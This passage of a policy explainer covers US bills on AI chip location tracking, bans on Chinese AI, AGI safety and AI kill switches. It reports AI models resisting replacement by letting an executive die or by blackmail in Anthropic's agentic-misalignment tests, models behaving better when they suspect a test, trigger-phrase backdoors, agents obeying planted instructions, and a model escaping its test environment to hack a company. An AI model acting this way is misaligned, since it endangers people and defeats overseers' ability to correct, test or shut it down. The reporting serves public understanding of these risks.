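| What companies report | Credible information about diversion or tampering | Failure of a check to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, and evidence of tampering |
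| Study of stronger safeguards | Within one year | Within two years |
| Adoption of stronger safeguards | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |

The choice of methods is the most important change. A data-centre operator might never have to run a location check if Commerce accepted periodic audits instead. Rehman objects that the bill does not require surprise inspections, so a smuggler could prepare for a visit. But the reporting rule became stricter in one respect. The first version let a company wait until it had credible information about a problem, while the second would make it report a chip it could not account for, after a reasonable time to fix any fault.

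Huizenga offered a similar text in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), an American company could attest that its chips were accounted for only if it kept continuous, secure control of them. Commerce could apply different methods in different regions. But the amendment made the reporting requirement optional for Commerce, so the bill would lose much of its value if officials chose not to use the requirement. The Chip Security Act is now part of the defence bill negotiations.

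### Locating a chip by signal time

A location check can work without GPS. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. The signature identifies the chip, and the measured time sets a maximum for its distance from the server.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 800 km there and back, so the chip is within 400 km. The chip cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, because a round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds even through a perfectly straight cable.

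A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location, because indirect cable routes, network equipment and congestion all add delay. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to reply could be in Shenzhen or in the building next door. Officials would therefore need to repeat the test, keep the fastest result and put servers close to approved data centres. If replies stayed slow or stopped, officials would have a reason to inspect the site, but not proof of smuggling.

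A 400 km circle around Hanoi includes the Chinese city of Nanning, so a server in Hanoi would need faster replies from a chip to rule out a move across the border. A smuggler can delay a signal but cannot make it travel faster than light. To fake a nearby location, they would have to extract the chip's key or find another way to answer for the chip from a device near the server. Location checks also would not catch a Chinese company renting a chip that stays where it is supposed to be.

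TechSpot reported that Tim Fist, a former engineer who studies AI policy, said the timing method could identify a chip's country. Foster said Nvidia's chips already had much of the necessary technology, and the independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026).

### Smuggling estimates and cases

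At the June 2025 hearing, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told the committee that smugglers had sent about 100,000 advanced AI chips, worth $2 billion, to China the year before. He attributed the figure to two think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The study he was referring to, by Erich Grunewald and Fist, gave a much less certain estimate of between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips for 2024, with a median of 140,000. The Financial Times later reported more than $1 billion of smuggling in three months of 2025, a figure that FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) cited in support of the bill.

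Huang had said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, arguing partly that Nvidia's newest systems were too large to smuggle easily, since one can weigh nearly two tons. His denial became harder to believe a week before the committee vote in March 2026, when prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the indictment gave the bill new urgency.

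The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* described defendants who allegedly put dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels between machines. It also described a case against two Americans and a Chinese national over a plot to send China 600 Nvidia chips worth $170 million. At about $280,000 each, the "chips" were almost certainly servers containing several chips.

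These are allegations, and we can't tell from the cases how large the trade is. But they show why the bill's new list of methods matters. An auditor who counts boxes and reads labels could miss a dummy server, but the dummy could not sign a message with the real chip's key. The Transformer article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security has too few resources to follow shipments through many countries. A signal test would at least help the bureau decide where to send its inspectors.

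### Industry objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster has since said that Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, noted that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions. Nvidia already sells a tool called Fleet Intelligence which, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), lets customers monitor chips in different data centres and could indicate which country they are in. Locating a cooperative customer's chip therefore seems feasible, but it is still uncertain how well the method would work against determined smugglers,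 over many thousands of chips.

Security is a more serious objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that location checks would give attackers new vulnerabilities to exploit in the systems running on the chips. Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, from the CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, says the bill's text explicitly forbids such mechanisms. That overstates the clause it quotes, which says only that the law must not be read as requiring a kill switch and does not prohibit one. Huizenga's June amendment has similar wording and adds that the bill must not be read as requiring physical changes to hardware or anything that meaningfully weakens a chip's cybersecurity. A careful software check could meet those conditions, but it would still need protection from hackers.

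Chip companies also worry, with some reason, that tracking will put off foreign buyers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over supposed backdoors in its chips and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia said there were none. The sponsors respond that buyers who can prove where their chips are could receive larger shipments with less paperwork. Six companies that track sensitive exports support the bill and say it would make American chipmakers more competitive, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. Those companies could also gain business from the bill. The June amendment would let Commerce waive the rules if they were an undue burden on American competitiveness and certain other conditions applied.

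### The No Adversarial AI Act

Krishnamoorthi announced the bill on Chinese models at the hearing on June 25, 2025, where he also gave two demonstrations of DeepSeek. His staff had asked DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude to write a blog post promoting anorexia or bulimia as a healthy lifestyle. Claude refused and DeepSeek wrote the post, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's transcript. Clark agreed that this was unacceptable and said DeepSeek tested its models for alignment with Communist Party doctrine but made no other safety interventions.

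One prompt chosen by his staff cannot show how safe a model is in general, and Clark was speaking about a competitor. But wider testing by Cisco supports the concern, since R1 failed to block any of 50 harmful requests. Meta's Llama 3.1, an American model with public weights, failed 96 percent of the time, so poor safeguards were not limited to Chinese models. A ban on federal purchases also would not protect the teenagers Krishnamoorthi was talking about, who use the public app.

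His other exhibit, a screenshot of DeepSeek's privacy policy, was more relevant to the bill. Krishnamoorthi asked Clark whether federal agencies should avoid giving their data to China. Clark called that "eminently sensible" but said Anthropic would want to read the details.

The bill would require the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body that assesses risky suppliers, to publish and regularly update a list of AI from foreign adversaries. Agencies could not buy or use the listed systems, and would have to remove any they already had. They could make exceptions for research and testing, counterterrorism, or work essential to their missions. A company could get its product off the list by showing that it was free of foreign adversary control. Krishnamoorthi and Moolenaar introduced the bill in the House, and Republican Rick Scott and Democrat Gary Peters introduced a companion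 bill in the Senate.

Krishnamoorthi said, "The U.S. Government should not be sending our data to China, full stop." This is a good argument against using DeepSeek's app or online service. But an agency can download the weights and run the model on its own computers, so its questions need not reach DeepSeek. The weights are a file of numbers and cannot send data by themselves. If the agency connects the model to the internet or lets it use other software, it must secure those connections, as it would with an American model.

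There are other reasons for caution about downloaded models. They retain the political bias from DeepSeek's training, though not its online filter. Moolenaar's January 2026 letter, from the House Select Committee on the CCP, cited a CrowdStrike test in which R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned a connection to Uyghurs or Falun Gong. CrowdStrike could not determine why, so the result is not evidence of deliberate sabotage, but an agency would not want insecure code whatever the cause. In September 2025 the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that AI agents using a DeepSeek model were far more likely than those using leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

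These findings could justify banning particular models for sensitive work, even on an agency's own machines. They do not show that every Chinese model is unsafe for every use, which is roughly what a ban by country of origin assumes. The committee's report had also given a broader, industrial policy reason for the ban, which was to counter China's strategy of winning market share with cheap, open models. Krishnamoorthi did not make that argument at the hearing.

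A narrower ban has become law through the annual defence bill passed in December 2025, which requires the Defense Department to remove DeepSeek and High-Flyer AI from its systems. The No Adversarial AI Act does not appear to have become law, and it is not among the three chip measures that House and Senate leaders have agreed to add to this year's defence bill. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

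## AGI risk and the proposed AGI Safety Act

### Krishnamoorthi's argument

Krishnamoorthi set out his views on AGI at the June 25, 2025 hearing, where he also announced the No Adversarial AI Act. He first described Ann Johnson, who lost the ability to speak after a stroke. An implant now reads her brain signals, and an AI model turns them into speech. He then showed an exchange in which a teenager told a therapy chatbot that he needed to get rid of his parents so that he and the AI could be together. The chatbot replied, "That sounds perfect, Bobby."

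Krishnamoorthi wanted the United States to follow Illinois, whose legislature had just passed a bill to ban therapy chatbots, and to leave "AI nightmares" to the CCP, according to the transcript from the House Select Committee on the CCP. His examples from China were a robot dog firing a machine gun and Huawei software that could set off a "Uyghur alarm" for the police. Huawei has said the software was only a test.

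The chatbot was probably American. The exchange appears to come from an experiment Time had reported that month, in which a psychiatrist posed as a troubled boy called Bobby on Replika, an app from a San Francisco company. The example is a good argument for regulating AI in the US, but it doesn't show that American AI is benign and Chinese AI dangerous. It was also pointed, because Congress was then debating a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that could have blocked the Illinois ban. The Senate voted the moratorium down a week later.

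To explain AGI, Krishnamoorthi played what he said was a clip from "The Matrix", in which the last humans fight "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". He defined AGI as AI that "meets or exceeds human capabilities and can take action without human intervention". He said that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, and that the result would inevitably try to "surveil and suppress us at every turn".

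Krishnamoorthi was describing two different dangers. In the film nobody controls the machines, while an AI that carries out surveillance for Beijing is doing what its owners want. Building AGI first would help the United States guard against Chinese control. But if nobody can control AGI, an American system could be as harmful as a Chinese one, and a race would increase the danger by leaving both sides less time for testing. He recognised this second danger. He cited a report that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist before he left the company, had wanted to "build a bunker before we release AGI", and said that companies should build safer AI instead of bunkers. He said AI, whether American or Chinese, "should not be released until we know it is safe".

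His definition would be hard to use in a law. Current models are better than most people at some tasks and worse at others, and he did not say how many human capabilities an AGI must match. OpenAI defines AGI a little more specifically, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The second half of Krishnamoorthi's definition, about acting without human intervention, already fits many ordinary AI agents.

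He gave no evidence for the all-out push either. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, openly aim to build AGI, and Beijing published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. But the government's main AI policy since the hearing, the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, is mostly about getting factories, hospitals and offices to use AI. China is competing hard in AI, but it is less clear that its leaders are racing for AGI in particular.

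Krishnamoorthi ended with two ways he thought the United States was harming itself. About 70 percent of America's AI researchers were born or educated abroad, he said, so "we cannot be deporting the people we depend on to build AI". He also opposed cuts to federal science agencies such as the National Science Foundation, whose grants he credited with advances like Johnson's. The administration had proposed cutting the foundation's budget by more than half, but Congress later kept most of the money.

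The 70 percent figure is close to what the think tank MacroPolo found when it studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2019. MacroPolo's result covers only elite researchers in the United States, not everyone who works on AI, and is based on where they earned their first degrees. In its 2022 update, slightly more of these researchers had earned those degrees in China than in the United States. That strengthens Krishnamoorthi's point but also makes it more awkward for a committee that worries about Chinese espionage. Moolenaar asked Clark how the country could welcome people from authoritarian states without taking on too much risk. Clark, an immigrant, suggested starting with university students in science and engineering.

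### The experiment with a trapped executive

Krishnamoorthi ended his questioning of Clark by asking about an experiment that Anthropic had published the week before. In his telling, Anthropic "created an AI named Alex" and told it that a man named Kyle wanted to replace it, and when Alex had the chance to let Kyle die, it chose to save itself. Clark answered that Anthropic puts its models into extreme situations and that "sometimes they take actions which we then need to study", then said "Correct" when Krishnamoorthi pressed him for a yes or no.

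Anthropic's report, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), broadly supports this account, but Alex was a role the researchers gave to existing models, not a new AI. The whole study tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and others. Each model handled email for a fictional company. In the lethal version, the executive who plans to replace the model is stuck in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model can cancel the automatic emergency call. A majority of the models cancelled it when they faced replacement and their instructions also conflicted with the executive's plans. Clark's "sometimes" therefore made the behaviour sound rarer than it was.

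The researchers built the scenario to leave the model few ways to protect its goal except a harmful one, and they called it extremely contrived. They also said they had seen no such behaviour in real use. A majority of models chose the harmful option in this test, but that result can't be used to estimate how often an office assistant would endanger someone.

A related test, in which the model could blackmail an executive over an affair, gives some reason to doubt that the models were simply playing along with an obvious fiction. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in under 7 percent of those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test. What a model writes is imperfect evidence of how it processes its situation, but the difference is worrying. It also makes safety testing harder, because a model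 that can recognise a test may behave better during it than afterwards.

In the main test, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 blackmailed the executive in 79 percent of runs and the American model Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 percent, so the experiment does not support a simple contrast between the two countries. Clark acknowledged at the hearing that models from every major laboratory behaved in similar ways. He argued for American leadership on the grounds that American companies study and publish such failures, so "we can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China".

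### What the witnesses thought

Clark's position was the closest to Krishnamoorthi's. He said that winning the race to build powerful AI was "necessary, but not sufficient", because the United States also had to get safety right. He expected powerful AI, which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre, by late 2026 or early 2027. Dusty Johnson, the South Dakota Republican, suggested that safety and speed conflicted. Clark disagreed, comparing AI to cars, which people buy partly because they trust the seat belts and airbags. That comparison works for safety features that customers can see and want, but if a rule delays a release for months of testing, a competitor may release first.

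Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official, thought there were two races. One was an ordinary contest with China for commercial and military advantage, which he wanted America to win. The other was a race toward superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, which he described as "humanity against time". He thought the danger would begin when an AI could build its own successors. He asked Congress for a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control of AI. He also said that if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, Washington should consider a narrow dialogue with Beijing that included ways to verify any promises. Beall's distinction resolves much of the confusion in Krishnamoorthi's speech, because a country can compete in the first race while seeking limits in the second.

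Thomas Mahnken, who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, was more worried about going too slowly. He said the United States could fail by carelessly letting China take its technology and data, but also "if we take counsel of our fears" and lose momentum. He had in mind measures such as a rule against releasing AI until we know it is safe. He suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks. This was an overstatement, since China's official AI safety framework of 2024 mentions loss of human control, and several Chinese companies had signed voluntary safety commitments that December, though it is unclear how much these commitments restrain anyone.

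Some members went further than Krishnamoorthi. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own AI systems in a way that would affect everyone. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted an international AI agreement like the Geneva Conventions.

People who work on AI safety were pleasantly surprised by the hearing as a whole. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and AI policy researcher, called it "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quoted him in *Congress Asks Better Questions* but was much more critical of Krishnamoorthi, writing that the opening had filled him with despair and that the film clip was not even from "The Matrix". He agreed with the rule about safe release and the case for immigrant researchers. He also thought Clark kept retreating from the most alarming things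 he could have told Congress.

### What the AGI Safety Act would have required

Krishnamoorthi said at the hearing that he was working on a bill, the AGI Safety Act, that would "require AGI to be aligned with human values" and to comply with the laws that apply to humans. He called this "just common sense". He does not appear to have introduced the bill in the seventeen months since. No text, bill number or cosponsor is known, so his description at the hearing is the only available source.

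Mowshowitz agreed that it was common sense, and added that nobody has any idea how to make AGI meet either requirement. Even with better methods, a law would have to define whose values count. Americans disagree about abortion, religion and the limits of free speech, so an AI cannot match everyone's views. The Select Committee had criticised DeepSeek for building in Beijing's official values. A US law that let officials choose an AI's values would raise a similar objection, and probably a First Amendment challenge. The bill would be easier to defend if "human values" meant a few things that nearly everyone accepts, such as not killing people and not resisting shutdown.

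It is also unclear what would count as proof. A tester can show that a model behaves badly, but a clean result may only mean that the tester did not find the situation in which it does. Clark told the committee that developers can train a model to behave normally until it meets a trigger phrase, and that it might take an Anthropic team a month to check one model for this. If "know it is safe" means certainty, the rule would amount to a ban on AGI, and if it means passing agreed tests, somebody has to write them. When Khanna asked whether some independent checks should be mandatory for high-risk AI, Clark said it was too early because industry and government first needed to agree on the tests, which he hoped they would do within a year.

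The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, was the obvious body to write the tests. A month before the hearing, Krishnamoorthi and Moolenaar had asked Commerce to give the institute a larger role, but their purpose was to understand and prepare for China's progress in AI. *Select Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute's Role* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party Democrats, 2025) presented the request as a response to a Chinese threat. In June the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

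The requirement to obey human laws is more promising, because statutes and court decisions are at least written down. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues also argued in 2025 that companies should design AI agents to follow the law. But an AI cannot pay a fine or go to prison, so a person or company must be responsible for what it does. If an AI agent blackmailed someone when neither its developer nor its user wanted it to, prosecutors might have nobody to charge, because extortion normally requires intent. Congress could make the developer pay for the harm regardless of fault or only if it had been careless, or it could put the duty on the business using the agent, but Krishnamoorthi did not choose among these options.

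Human laws also have gaps when applied to AI. No criminal code forbids a person from copying himself onto another computer or designing a more intelligent successor, because people can't do either, but these are among the AI behaviors that most worry safety researchers.

Congress could keep an unsafe Chinese model out of American app stores, as it tried to do with TikTok, and punish companies that sell it in the United States. But it could not stop a Chinese developer from releasing the model in China or publishing its weights for anyone to download. Export controls might delay the model by limiting the developer's computing power. Krishnamoorthi would need Beijing's agreement to apply his rule to AI in China, which he did not mention at the hearing.

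### The kill switch bill and the proposed ban

Two later bills tried to address dangerous AI more specifically. The California Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. Moran sits on the Select Committee, and at the 2025 hearing he had questioned Clark and Beall about AI that conducts its own research. The new bill gained urgency from an accident during testing, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped its closed environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Krishnamoorthi's rule about release would not have prevented the accident, because it happened before the tests were finished.

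Under the bill, developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut off their models. They would also have to report incidents and preserve the records. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that could cause catastrophic harm. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the Commerce Department had recently resorted to an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities because it lacked a better legal power.

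The bill covers companies with $500 million in revenue or models that use $100 million of computing power, according to Katie Couric Media's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI "Kill Switch" Bill After OpenAI Security Scare*, which puts the maximum fine at $20 million a day. The Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* puts it at $20 million per violation. It is much easier to check whether a company can switch off its model than whether the model has good values. But a switch cannot reach copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, and a model that escapes may copy itself somewhere its developer does not control.

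Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would go much further. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, proposes pausing advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a review process in place. The bill would also ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

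Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks. That is close to Krishnamoorthi's definition of AGI, so they would ban roughly what he proposed to allow once it was aligned and obeyed the law. They also want export controls to stop anyone in the world from building superintelligence, whereas Krishnamoorthi wants export controls to help America win. Neither bill's announcement lists him as a supporter, and his position on both is unclear.

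### Talks with China

For more than a year after the hearing, Krishnamoorthi's advice on negotiating with Beijing focused entirely on competition. Before Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025, he listed his priorities in the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party Democrats' *Select Committee Democrats Outline Priorities Ahead of Trump–Xi Meeting at APEC Summit* (2025), and mentioned AI only as a reason not to trade away export controls. He said much the same before the May 2026 Beijing summit, in the same group's *Select Committee Democrats Outline Priorities Ahead of Trump–Xi Meeting in Beijing* (2026). He mentioned neither AGI nor AI safety on either occasion.

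By September 2026 many House Democrats wanted talks with China about AI itself. Meeks, Bera and Sara Jacobs of California led an appeal for such talks, described in the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026). Meeks and Bera had worked with Krishnamoorthi on chip controls. On September 23, the day before Xi was due at the White House, all eleven Democrats on the Select Committee, including Krishnamoorthi, urged Trump to make AI a central topic of the meeting.

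Khanna held a virtual hearing the same day on a binding US-China agreement to pace AI development and reduce the risk of losing control of AI. *Latest News* (2026), from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, mentions only Khanna in connection with the hearing, so it is unclear whether Krishnamoorthi took part.

He addressed the subject himself in the Bloomberg interview of November 2026, where he also demanded tighter chip controls. According to EconoTimes, he wanted Trump to discuss AI regulation during his upcoming talks in China, but thought US enforcement should go ahead without waiting for Chinese cooperation. The practical case for this is that American companies build the most capable models, so American rules would cover many of the most dangerous systems at once, while a treaty could take years. Mahnken's objection still applies, because a country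 that restrains only its own companies may lose its lead. Krishnamoorthi's position makes most sense if Clark was right that safety slows development only slightly.

The two governments were already talking by then. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), the notice for a November 23 event, described a formal dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about emergencies. Such a channel could help if an AI system escaped in one country and attacked computers in the other, but it would not require either side to test a model before releasing it.

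Khanna wants much more than this. At an unofficial hearing in early December, he repeated his proposals for a treaty with a global pause on AGI and on AI that improves itself, mandatory kill switches and audits, and verification that Beijing is complying. Krishnamoorthi has not publicly endorsed a pause. According to IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026), Khanna conceded that a comprehensive treaty "will not happen tomorrow" under Trump and proposed narrower steps, starting with AI-driven cyberattacks that could bring down the internet in both countries.
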